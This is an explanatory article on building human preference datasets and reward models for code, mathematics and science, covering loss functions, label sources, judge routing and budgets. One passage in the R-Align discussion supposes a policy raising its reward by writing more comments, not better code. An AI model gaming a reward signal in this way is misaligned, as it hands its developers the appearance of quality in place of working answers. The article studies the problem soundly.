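# Collecting human preference data for reward models in science, mathematics and code

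## How a preference label becomes a reward

A reward model scores a language model's answers, giving higher scores to those that people prefer. Developers train it on preference labels, each of which records one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt, and often how strong the preference was. They then train the language model using the reward model's scores in place of those people's judgement, because the language model produces far more answers than anyone could read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

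Much of the early work on RLHF concerned summaries and everyday conversation, where hardly any answer is simply correct. Code, mathematics and science are technical domains, which here means that some aspects of an answer can be checked and others are a matter of judgement. For example, a programmer can test whether a function returns the correct value, but has to judge whether it has enough comments. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) isolates such judgements by showing experts two solutions to one Python problem that differ along a single axis, such as the amount of commenting. Even the checking is hard to automate fully, since unit tests are "inherently incomplete" (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026).

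### From two answers to a score

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and two language models answer. The first function sorts a copy of the list and returns the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when the length is even. The second sorts the list in place and always returns the element just past the halfway point. An annotator, a person who produces labels, runs both on the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The first function returns 2.5, which is correct, and the second returns 3. The annotator marks the first response "much better", which makes it the preferred response of the pair and the other the rejected response.

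The label contains no score. To get scores out of it, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule published in 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item wins the comparison. Write Δ for the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. Then

P(preferred response wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

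loss = −ln P

If the reward model gives the correct median function 2.3 and the faulty one 1.2, the gap is 1.1, and the formula gives a predicted preference of 75% and a loss of about 0.29. If the scores were reversed, the predicted preference would be 25% and the loss about 1.39. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with a push proportional to 1 − P. Pairs ranked the wrong way therefore contribute much more than pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin, which contribute almost nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that over tens of thousands of pairs this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. It also calls the Bradley-Terry model deliberately minimal, in that it does not imply that human values are really a single number.

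The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so they have no natural zero. Scores of −14.1 and −15.2 would give the same 75%. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt doesn't change how well they fit the training data. A score of 2.3 therefore only ranks the median function against other answers to the same request, and doesn't show that the function works.

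### What "much better" changes

The basic formula treats every label alike. The annotator who found a wrong median and an annotator who slightly preferred one correct function for its comments would have the same effect on the model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a project of the chip maker NVIDIA, tested two ways of using the strength of the preference, which they coded as m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The version that did best simply multiplies the loss:

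scaled loss = −m · ln P

| Score gap Δ | Predicted preference | Slightly better (m = 1) | Better (m = 2) | Much better (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| −1.1 | 25% | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.16 |

For the median pair, the "much better" label triples the loss, from 0.29 to 0.86, and triples the gradient with respect to the scores. This has about the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data. The predicted preference stays at 75% because the label changes only how much the pair counts, not the Bradley-Terry rule.

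The alternative was margin loss, an earlier method that subtracts m from the gap before applying the formula, so a "much better" pair still incurs a high loss until its gap is well above 3. At a gap of 1.1, the loss is about 2.04, even though the model has already ranked the pair correctly. Wang and colleagues suspected that losses this large could push a model away from correct predictions. They also argued that scaling should make training less sensitive to annotators' mistakes, because people err more often on slight preferences, which carry the least weight.

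The evidence comes from RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. When all three versions started from the same model, training with the scaled loss gave a score of 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for both the plain and margin losses. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 93.7% for the scaled loss, 92.7% for the plain loss and 93.0% for the margin loss. These are modest gains on one test. On the mathematics and code part of RewardBench, the plain loss scored higher than the scaled loss in the first comparison (97.9% to 96.0%) and lower in the second (95.4% to 96.7%), so the case for scaling is weaker for technical answers than for the test as a whole.

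Preference strength can still be expected to matter in technical work because the labelling guidelines tie it to correctness. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators should choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other is not, and "slightly better" only when the responses don't differ in correctness or in how well they follow the request. Multiplying by m thus gives errors of fact about three times the weight of small differences in presentation. However, a major difference in readability can also justify "much better", so the labels don't cleanly separate correctness from presentation.

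### Reward models that write before they score

The reward models described so far are scalar reward models. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last stage, which would normally choose the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. A generative reward model can still write text, so it writes an assessment of the response or the pair, then gives a score or picks the better response. For the median function, it might work through the list 1, 2, 3, 4 in text before deciding.

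Generative reward models are trained on preference labels differently. The model typically writes an assessment and a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the person's choice and 0 if it doesn't. This method uses the label to check only the verdict, not the reasons given in the assessment.

Reward models judge more accurately when they reason in writing first, but this takes much more computation. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to name the better response in its first word and to reason at length before choosing. Averaged over three benchmarks, its immediate verdicts were right 77.6% of the time and its reasoned ones 84.2%. A scalar model can come close to the reasoned verdicts if it has enough data. In the same comparison, one of the same size and family, trained on far more labels, averaged 83.2%. A scalar model needs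 about as much computation as generating one word fragment, whereas a generative model may write hundreds. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, estimate that a generative model therefore uses more than a hundred times as much computation per judgement. This matters a great deal in RLHF because the reward model has to score every answer the language model tries.

### From scores to a trained policy

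In the last step, the language model being trained, called the policy, answers prompts, and the reward model scores its answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective as the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting behaviour. The penalty helps preserve what the policy could already do.

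In one common method, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the procedure compares each answer's score with the average of the others. Say four new median functions score 2.3, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9. The first is about 1.07 above the average of the other three, so the update makes answers like it more probable. The last is 0.8 below the average of the other three, so the update makes answers like it less probable. Any constant added to all four scores cancels out, so the method doesn't need the scores to have a fixed zero.

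HelpSteer2-Preference trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in this way, with four answers per prompt. The model's score rose from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which a GPT-4 model judges the answers against those of a fixed baseline model. Scores changed little on two tests with checkable answers, rising from 80.5 to 83.5 on the coding test HumanEval and falling from 91.6 to 90.9 on the school mathematics test GSM8K. Judged quality can therefore rise sharply while measured correctness changes little. The result is only weak evidence of what technical labels could do, because the labels came from general requests, with coding prompts left out.

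### Where the labels have come from

The first public preference datasets each served one kind of task. OpenAI released comparisons of summaries. Others used existing online votes, among them a Stack Exchange collection for software questions and Stanford Human Preferences, which covers 18 Reddit forums. The latter has 385,000 comparisons, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), and infers that a comment was preferred if it was posted later than the other comment but still scored higher. Votes are plentiful and easy to collect, but they don't show whether the voter ran the code.

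Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released in April 2022, was the first open human-labelled set for general conversation, with more than 160,000 pairs. Later researchers found it noisy. A large Llama model trained on it got no more than 60% of the harder conversational pairs in RewardBench right (guessing would get 50%), while the same model trained on NVIDIA's later HelpSteer2 data got above 80%. One response to the noise was to use GPT-4 instead of human annotators. UltraFeedback, from October 2023, contains GPT-4's ratings of four answers to each of 64,000 prompts, which other developers converted into pairs. These labels are limited by GPT-4's judgement, and GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. OpenAI's terms of use also restrict some commercial uses of the data.

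NVIDIA's HelpSteer series kept human annotators and tightened the instructions, training and checks. HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, is an open set of 40,476 human-labelled comparisons in four subsets: General, STEM, Code and Multilingual. Specialists labelled the last three. STEM annotators needed relevant degrees, Code annotators needed software engineering experience, and Multilingual annotators needed fluency in the language.

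Developers still train on HelpSteer3, usually mixed with other data. *Themis* (2026), a project on reward models for code, takes pairs with strong preferences from its General and STEM subsets. *RightDiff* (2026) combines HelpSteer3 data with pairs made by planting bugs in working programs, so the original program is known to be the better version.

### Accuracy and the policy it produces

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs (pairs it did not see in training) in which it scores the preferred response higher. Measuring accuracy requires only more labels. But developers ultimately want a good policy, and a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts how good the policy trained with it will be.

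In HelpSteer3-Preference, reward models with higher benchmark accuracy did not always produce better policies. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting policy with three reward models and compared the results on Arena Hard. The reward model trained on the Multilingual subset had the highest accuracy on RM-Bench, 82.4%, but its policy scored only 69.8 on Arena Hard. The one trained on General, STEM and Code had 79.9% accuracy, and its policy scored 87.0. An older reward model had just 70.7% accuracy, but its policy scored 80.7. The older model also ranked last of the three on a second benchmark, JudgeBench.

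Earlier studies found similar results. In 2024 Wen, Lou and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that a reward model's accuracy had a weak positive relation to the quality of the resulting policy, and that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that the best policies in its experiments came from moderately accurate reward models. Shang and colleagues later trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They used another reward model as the stand-in for true quality, so their figures measure agreement with that model, not directly with people.

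One cause is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. A reward model that gives the correct median function a reward of 1.21 and the faulty one 1.20 ranks the pair correctly, but the policy gets almost no signal from a difference of 0.01. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it barely separates the answers the policy is likely to write. The same reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly, so no score computed without reference to the policy can establish how well the reward model will train it. Another cause is that benchmarks use answers from other models, which may differ from the policy's own.

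Some ranking mistakes harm training more than others. Suppose a policy mostly writes median functions that work only for odd-length lists, and seldom writes a fully correct one. If the reward model gives the partly correct version a respectable score, training can stall at that version for a long time because the policy produces it so often. A reward model that wrongly gave it a very low score would be less accurate but might get the policy to the correct function sooner. Shang and colleagues proved that such helpful errors exist in a simplified setting with a single prompt.

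A reward model can also choose correctly for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models that were almost tied on HelpSteer3 pairs, at 74.1% and 74.7%, and used each to train the same policy. With the first, the policy kept improving, but with the second, its average score over general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. A likely cause is that the second model's written reasons did not match a reference explanation in 59.0% of its correct choices on HelpSteer3, against 40.0% for the first. Across the reward models tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policy, which rose to 0.95 when only choices made for the right reason were counted. The number of reward models was small, and another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, both assembled the reference explanations and judged the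 matches, so the 0.95 is probably too high. In the median example, if a reward model prefers the correct function because of its comment, the label still counts as correctly predicted, but the policy can raise its score by writing more comments.

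## Which labels to get from people, tests and models

A project that collects preference labels for technical answers must first decide where to get each label. Paying specialists to find errors that a short script would catch for a fraction of a cent wastes money, but scripts alone provide no labels for matters of judgement such as readability.

| Source of labels | What it can settle | What it leaves open | Main cost |
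|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Whether code gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Other inputs, readability, most security flaws | Good tests and an environment where the code runs |
| Answer keys | Whether the final answer matches | The reasoning behind it, and questions without a single answer | Reliable keys |
| Formal proof checkers | Whether a proof follows from its axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the question, and whether a reader can follow the proof | Translation into a formal language |
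| Code history | Which version the developers kept | Why they kept it | Heavy filtering |
| Planted bugs | Which of two programs someone damaged | Everything except correctness | One model call per pair, plus checks |
| Language-model judges | Almost any comparison, with uneven reliability | Errors that the judges share | Computation |
| People | What readers and users prefer, and correctness if they have time and tools | Errors outside their expertise | Wages, recruitment and training |

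### Tests, answer keys and proof checkers

Unit tests can label a preference pair without an annotator when one response passes and the other fails. *Themis* gives several reasons why such execution feedback cannot supply all the labels for code. The most basic is that the code has to run by itself, whereas most real code depends on other files and libraries, and generating tests for whole repositories is difficult. This requirement also rules out most code in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at a time. Training a model only on self-contained programs therefore leaves out most of the code that developers usually write.

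Developers who have no tests often ask a language model to write them, then check the tests against programs that a model also wrote. This circular check can produce faulty tests. Suppose seven of ten generated median functions return the element just past the halfway point. A method that trusts the majority would record 3 as the expected answer for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and would fail the three correct functions.

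Correct tests have gaps too. They usually contain only valid inputs, so they may not check that a function rejects an empty list when its specification requires it to. They also don't measure readability, and they provide little information about efficiency or security. Developers can time a program, but *Themis* notes that timings are noisy unless the environment is tightly controlled. Static analysers, which scan code for known dangerous patterns, miss vulnerabilities that depend on other packages or on what happens while the program runs.

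The main reply is that checkable rewards work very well where they apply. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy is rewarded when its answer matches the key or its code passes the tests, with no reward model involved. *Themis* argues for reward models, but it describes test execution as the dominant source of rewards in training for code as of May 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was trained largely in this way. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known correct answer, it picked the better response in 92.9% of coding pairs and 80.4% of mathematics pairs, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o, an older general model, did so in 59.5% and 75.0%. The two models differ in more than their rewards, and the coding set is small, so the comparison only suggests how much the rewards contributed.

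These results are a good reason to use tests first, and even to skip the reward model for tasks that tests cover fully. Tests don't help to choose between two programs that both pass.

Answer keys have a similar limit in mathematics. They check only the final answer, so they can't detect when a solution reached it through two errors that cancel out, or distinguish a clear correct solution from a muddled one. *Themis* includes 1,042 mathematics pairs in which both responses reach the same final answer, to teach its reward models about qualities other than correctness.

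A formal proof checker such as Lean is much stricter than an answer key because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. Someone first has to write the theorem and the proof in the checker's language. If one proof passes and the other fails, the label is about as reliable as a label can be, provided the formal statement matches the question. A mistranslated theorem can still have a valid proof. Rejection is weaker evidence than acceptance, since a sound argument may fail because of one missing detail. Many science questions and most requests for an explanation have no formal version to check.

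### Turning code history into preference pairs

When developers improve a program, they presumably prefer the new version to the old one. *Themis* uses such pairs of versions as the largest single source for Themis-CodePreference, a dataset of more than 350,000 preference pairs. The dataset covers eight programming languages and five criteria: functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security.

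| Source | Pairs | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Merged GitHub commits | 126,586 | The version after the change |
| CodeR-Pile, a code search dataset | 77,153 | Code that matches the query, against a near miss |
| Existing answers with planted bugs | 54,969 | The original code |
| ProSec, a set of model-written security fixes | 37,690 | The repaired code |
| Venus and CodeNet, sets of contest solutions | 38,603 | The solution at least five times as efficient in time or memory |
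| Smaller sets of repairs, speed-ups and security fixes | The remainder | The repaired, faster or safer code |

A commit is a saved change to a project, usually with a short message describing it. The project turned commits into pairs as follows:

1. A database query found commits in openly licensed GitHub projects that changed only one file. It excluded uninformative messages such as "wip" and "made it work".
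2. Language models proposed search terms for each criterion, such as "memory leak" or "sql injection". The project used the commits found with these terms to train a small classifier for each criterion, which then picked out many more.
3. The project kept a commit only if it belonged to a merged pull request, meaning that the maintainers had accepted the change, and if nobody had later undone it. The repository needed at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.
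4. Several language models read the old file, the new file and the message. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the change improved the criterion and whether it did anything else. The project dropped changes with mixed or unclear aims.
5. A language model wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer, in the style of a Stack Overflow question or a course assignment, for example. The new file became the preferred response and the old file the rejected one.

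Further filters removed near-duplicates, trivial code and any prompt that shared a run of 13 words with one of five benchmarks. All the training commits date from before March 2019. The project's own benchmark uses later commits from other repositories, so a reward model can't do well on it by memorizing the training code.

The fourth step is necessary because a commit message can be wrong or incomplete. A developer might write "speed up median" for a change that also fixes a bug. A pair built from that commit would train a reward model to attribute the improvement to speed when it came from correctness.

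A merged commit is good evidence that someone who knew the project wanted the change and that a maintainer accepted it. It doesn't show how strongly they preferred the new version, and the maintainer may have approved a larger pull request without looking closely at this file. No one chose between the old and new files as answers to the request, because a model wrote the request afterwards. A change can also suit one project's conventions and be pointless elsewhere. Commits from before 2019 also contain some outdated libraries and coding habits.

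The planted bugs supplement the commits, because most commits contain code written by people, whereas a reward model in training has to score code written by a language model. To make these pairs, a model receives a problem and a correct solution, then adds a bug to the solution. The instructions ask for functional or logical errors, allow small syntax errors, and forbid variable names or comments that hint at the bug. The two versions should look alike so that a reward model can't identify the worse one by its appearance. The label can still be wrong if the supposed bug turns out to be harmless. Bugs that a model invents on request may also differ from those it makes by accident.

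Reward models trained on the whole mixture beat earlier ones on all five criteria of the project's benchmark, which supports the method. But the commit pairs in that benchmark come from the same procedure, so the result can't show whether annotators would agree with the labels.

### Guiding model judges with human labels

Liu and colleagues at the company Skywork AI had 40 million public preference pairs of very uneven quality, over 99% of them with prompts or responses written by language models. Coding made up 32.7% of the prompts and mathematics 7.5%. People could check only a small part of the pairs, so the team used human labels to guide the models that checked the rest.

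In the first stage, a language model described each pair: the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to judge that pair. Annotators corrected the description and chose the better response. They could use search engines and language models, and for code they had a model run the program, but they remained responsible for the choice. The team called these human-verified labels "gold".

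The team then trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the gold pairs. For each gold pair, the team retrieved similar unchecked pairs, with more where the reward model did worse. They retrieved eight if the reward model ranked the gold pair wrongly, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. For example, they retrieved two new pairs if p was 75%, and one if it was 95%. A group of language models labelled the new pairs after seeing up to eight similar gold examples. The team repeated the cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

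The second stage used no new human labels. It kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model agreed with it, and otherwise used language models to choose the label, again using gold examples. A separate reward model trained only on gold labels provided another check. The final set has 26 million pairs.

Filtering mattered more than volume. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs hardly improved the reward model. About 290,000 filtered pairs in that version were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

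A smaller experiment on the first cycle shows where the benefit came from. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The team then varied what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
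| The same, plus the description of the pair | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Unaided human judgement therefore added only 0.4 points, and most of the 3.2-point gain came from better instructions and tools. This is plausible for technical pairs, since an annotator who cannot run a program or look up a fact often has to guess.

Liu and colleagues also labelled the gold pairs again by several methods and measured how often each matched the original choice:

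| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

This doesn't prove that the last method is more accurate than people, because the annotators who made the original choices used language models, which favours methods that use them too.

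Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labeling over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. These prices are for trained in-house staff who used models for much of the checking. Specialists who work through a long program themselves cost far more.

### Sending the hard items to people

If people can label only a fraction of the pairs, they should label those that models are likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) finds such pairs with a reward model. A language model first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The procedure then sorts the pairs by the reward model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the labelled loser. A large positive difference means the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data. If the difference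 is strongly negative, the procedure reverses the label. People label the doubtful pairs ranked next to these, and the cycle starts again with a new reward model.

On two datasets, HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. Neither dataset is technical, and the saving may be smaller for code. The method depends on the language model's errors being exceptions that are easy to detect. If the language model regularly prefers the program with the longer explanation, the reward model will learn that preference too, and the mislabelled pairs will look correct.

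Other systems choose between judges that use less computation and judges that use more before they involve a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) sorts items from an online shop into those a model can label directly, those it should reason about first, and those that need a person because both automatic methods are unreliable. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) limits the total computation and trains a small network to decide which comparisons go to a judge that reasons at length. It took half of its 40,000 training examples from mathematics and code pairs, because general preference data contained too few problems that need reasoning. With the same amount of computation, the network's choices gave higher accuracy than sending comparisons to the reasoning judge at random.

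Disagreement among models is another sign that an item is hard, and it needs no reward model. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six language models label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions, following written instructions drafted by two experts. They measured disagreement on each item as

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum runs over the labels, and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each picks a different label. A project that applies this to preference pairs should note that two options can never produce a D of 1 with six models. A five-to-one split gives 0.25 and an even split only 0.39, so it would need a lower threshold.

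Experts then labelled items on which the models disagreed strongly and explained their reasons. A language model used these explanations to rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, models matched the experts' labels on 64.9% of test items, compared with 57.8% with instructions that the experts had refined over six months of weekly meetings. When experts instead answered general questions about the difficult cases, the best result was 60.5%. The experts' effort was more useful here than in ordinary labelling, because a rule written from one hard case also applies to later ones. But 64.9% is still low, and nobody has shown the same gain for code.

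When models disagree about a label, experts may disagree too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students, and clearer instructions brought both groups closer together. If the same holds for code, some of the pairs that a project sends to people because models disagree will have no settled answer. One specialist's label on such a pair may be little better than chance, so the project should get several labels, improve the guidelines or drop the pair.

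Agreement among models can mislead as well. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that judges with different names or prompts may add almost nothing to the judgements already collected. If three judges all overlook the empty list, their agreement is no more informative than a single judgement.

### What people add when models are better at the task

Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and more reliable than the study's human annotators on mathematics and coding questions, partly because few annotators are expert in every kind of problem. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with the doctoral students about as often as the students agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the students much less often. It is therefore seldom worth paying an ordinary annotator for an unaided opinion on whether a program is correct.

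Human filtering helped the Skywork reward model much more than filtering by models, partly because the annotators had models to help them. The early model judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also far weaker than the models of late 2026, and the Skywork team suggested that weak judges might explain the small gain from model filtering. The gap of 2.2 points is therefore likely to be smaller today, at least for correctness.

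The case for human labels is stronger when the question is what people want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) repeats the common view that RLHF suits intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". A programmer can quickly tell that a function is tiresome to read but may struggle to write a rule that detects this. A model can predict that reaction, but checking the prediction requires labels from programmers. Someone also has to decide which criteria matter more when they conflict, such as whether a small gain in speed justifies code that is harder for a colleague to maintain.

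Projects lose information about people's judgments if they keep only the labels that models agree with. *RightDiff* had a large language model write assessments of about 109,000 existing pairs and kept those whose verdict matched the original label. This filter removes many bad labels and assessments. It also removes every pair on which the annotators were right and the model was wrong, and a reward model could learn the most about people from those pairs.

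### Dividing a budget over 10,000 coding prompts

Liu and colleagues give a sample budget of $50,000 for 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 guided model labels at $0.05 each and several million automatic checks at $0.01 each. The human and model labels alone use the full $50,000, leaving nothing for the checks. Labels from specialists would also cost far more than $0.50 each.

The following plan is for a project with a $30,000 budget and 10,000 coding prompts, each with two responses. All quantities and prices are illustrative assumptions. A specialist earns $60 an hour and needs 15 minutes per pair, so a label costs $15. Running three judge models from different developers on each pair, in both orders, costs $0.10 per pair in total. Tests exist or can be generated for 6,000 prompts, at $0.20 per prompt.

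| Step | Quantity | Unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and run tests | 6,000 prompts | $0.20 | $1,200 |
| Run three model judges | 10,000 pairs | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Pilot: three specialists on each of 100 pairs | 300 labels | $15 | $4,500 |
| Audit of automatic labels | 400 labels | $15 | $6,000 |
| Two specialists on each of 500 hard pairs | 1,000 labels | $15 | $15,000 |
| Third specialist where those two disagree | 150 labels | $15 | $2,250 |
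| Total | | | $29,950 |

Suppose the tests separate 2,400 pairs, with one program passing and the other failing. In 100 of these, all three judges prefer the program that failed. Those 100 go to specialists because the test may be wrong, and the other 2,300 keep the label from the tests. The tests did not separate or could not cover the remaining 7,600 pairs. The judges agree on 5,000 of them, which get the judges' label, and split on the other 2,600.

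The pilot uses 100 of the split pairs to find unclear points in the guidelines. Specialists then label the 100 suspicious test results and 400 more split pairs, chosen at random. The project drops the remaining 2,100 split pairs, which leaves 7,900 labelled pairs. For the same money, specialists alone could have labelled 2,000 pairs once each, and having them label all 10,000 would have cost $150,000. The mixed plan's data contain too few pairs that are hard to judge, because most of the dropped pairs are of that kind.

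The audit should come before the 500 hard pairs because its result may change how the project spends the rest of the budget. Specialists check 200 labels from tests and 200 from judges without seeing the automatic verdict. If they reject 10% of the judges' sample, the judges' true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%, which would mean several hundred wrong labels among the 5,000. If most of the rejected labels concern security, for example, the project could discard the judges' security labels and send those pairs to specialists. The audit takes a fifth of the budget because the judges may make the same errors, which checking their agreement would not reveal.

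## Preparing the prompts, response pairs and rating form

Before specialists can label anything, researchers have to choose prompts, get two responses to each and decide what the specialists will record. HelpSteer3-Preference documents each of these steps, and the choices it describes limit what a reward model can learn from the labels.

### Choosing prompts and skipping unsuitable ones

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from two collections of real conversations with chatbots. The Code and Multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023. The General and STEM prompts come from WildChat, which contains a million conversations and runs to April 2024. HelpSteer2-Preference had already used ShareGPT but left out its coding and multilingual prompts, so taking only those prompts from ShareGPT avoided overlap with that dataset.

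The team sampled coding prompts by programming language, roughly in proportion to each language's share of ShareGPT. The Code subset is 38.2% Python, 23.3% JavaScript, HTML and CSS combined, and 1.1% Rust, which is about 100 comparisons. Proportional sampling reflects what users ask for, but a project that needs a good reward model for Rust would have to collect more Rust comparisons. The team sampled General and STEM prompts by topic and complexity.

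Annotators then flag unsuitable prompts, which nobody rates. Outside the Code subset, one flag covers any task that requires people to write or understand non-trivial code, or that has such code in either response. Annotators keep questions about computing that need no code, such as how Python differs from C++. The flag keeps out guesses by people who can't program, but annotators skip the flagged tasks instead of passing them to programmers. A physics question therefore drops out of the STEM subset if one model answers it with a simulation script. A project on scientific computing should send such tasks to people who know both the science and programming.

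Other flags exclude requests that need the internet, attached files, images, information from after July 2024 or an answer of more than 2,000 words. Requests for medical, legal or financial advice are also excluded. These rules make the answers easier to check, but they rule out much of what programmers now ask coding agents to do, such as changing several files in a project.

Projects can also screen prompts automatically before paying for labels. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes such a filter, used in reinforcement learning for a model that handles images and text. The team generated several answers per prompt, scored them with its latest reward model, and dropped the prompt if the best score was barely above the average. In preference collection, the same filter would save specialists from comparing answers of equal quality. It would also remove prompts whose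 answers differ in quality but wrongly receive similar scores, so a project should keep a random sample of the rejected prompts.

### Pairing answers from different models

Two different models from a pool of 17 wrote the responses to each HelpSteer3-Preference prompt. All 17 were popular in August 2024 and had terms that allowed commercial use. They ranged in size from Google's Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, to NVIDIA's Nemotron 4, with 340 billion.

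Many prompts are conversations with several turns, in which annotators judge only the last answer. The team wanted no ChatGPT text in the data, so models from the pool rewrote the chatbot's earlier answers as well. The user's messages stayed the same, so a follow-up can refer to something that is no longer there. For example, a user might ask why the median function imports a library when the rewritten version doesn't. The team read about a hundred rewritten conversations and found such problems rare. When one occurs, annotators rate how well each response deals with the confusion.

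Responses from two different models are more likely to differ in approach, layout and kind of mistake than two responses from the same model. But some of these pairs are too easy to judge. If a tiny model writes a broken function and a model 170 times its size writes a working one, a specialist's label adds little to what a unit test would show.

The far stronger models of late 2026 make a different kind of mistake. A reward model can still learn from labels on 2024 answers that a function that fails on even-length lists is worse than one that works, and how specialists weigh a clear explanation against a complete one. But those answers include few examples of subtler mistakes, such as a small error in a long and otherwise excellent solution, because the models in the pool seldom wrote such solutions. A reward model trained only on these pairs may therefore give two strong answers almost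 the same score, which leaves the policy with little to learn from. This follows from how the pairs were made, but nobody has measured it here directly.

Old answers may lose less value than this suggests. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) trained an image-and-text model on 5,000 pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Preferred answers from a model weaker than the policy worked as well as answers from the much stronger GPT-4V (88.6 and 86.8 on a test of open-ended visual questions). However, the weaker model was only one version behind the policy, and the 2024 pool is much further behind the models of late 2026.

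### Pairing the policy's own answers

On-policy pairs consist of two answers from the current policy. All other pairs are off-policy. The pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, are off-policy for anyone training a newer model. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) points out that a fixed set of pairs cannot adapt as training changes the policy, whereas fresh samples reflect its current outputs. ByteDance Seed similarly collects human labels on answers sampled from its best current models, after removing near-duplicates and balancing the lengths.

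The two kinds of pair work best together, according to *Painting with Words* (2025), a study of image description. It trained reward models on answers from the policy, from three related models, or from both, and then trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy with each:

| Source of the answers | Open-ended visual questions | Detailed image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before this training | 72.8 | 25.6 |
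| The policy itself | 75.1 | 26.3 |
| Other models | 71.5 | 34.8 |
| Both | 78.3 | 37.7 |

Answers from other models helped a lot with descriptions, probably because they contained details that the policy rarely produced, but they slightly lowered the score on open-ended questions. Language and vision models supplied the labels, so the study shows the effect of where the answers came from, not the effect of human judgement.

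On-policy sampling still leaves the question of which two answers to compare. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derived how much a label tells a model under the Bradley-Terry rule. The information from one pair is proportional to

p(1 − p) · g gᵀ

where p is the probability that the first response wins. The vector g is the difference between the gradients of the two scores, which describes how differently the scores react to a change in the model's parameters. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the responses are equally good, and about 0.05 when one of them wins 95% of the time. For the same g, a close pair is therefore about five times as informative as a lopsided one.

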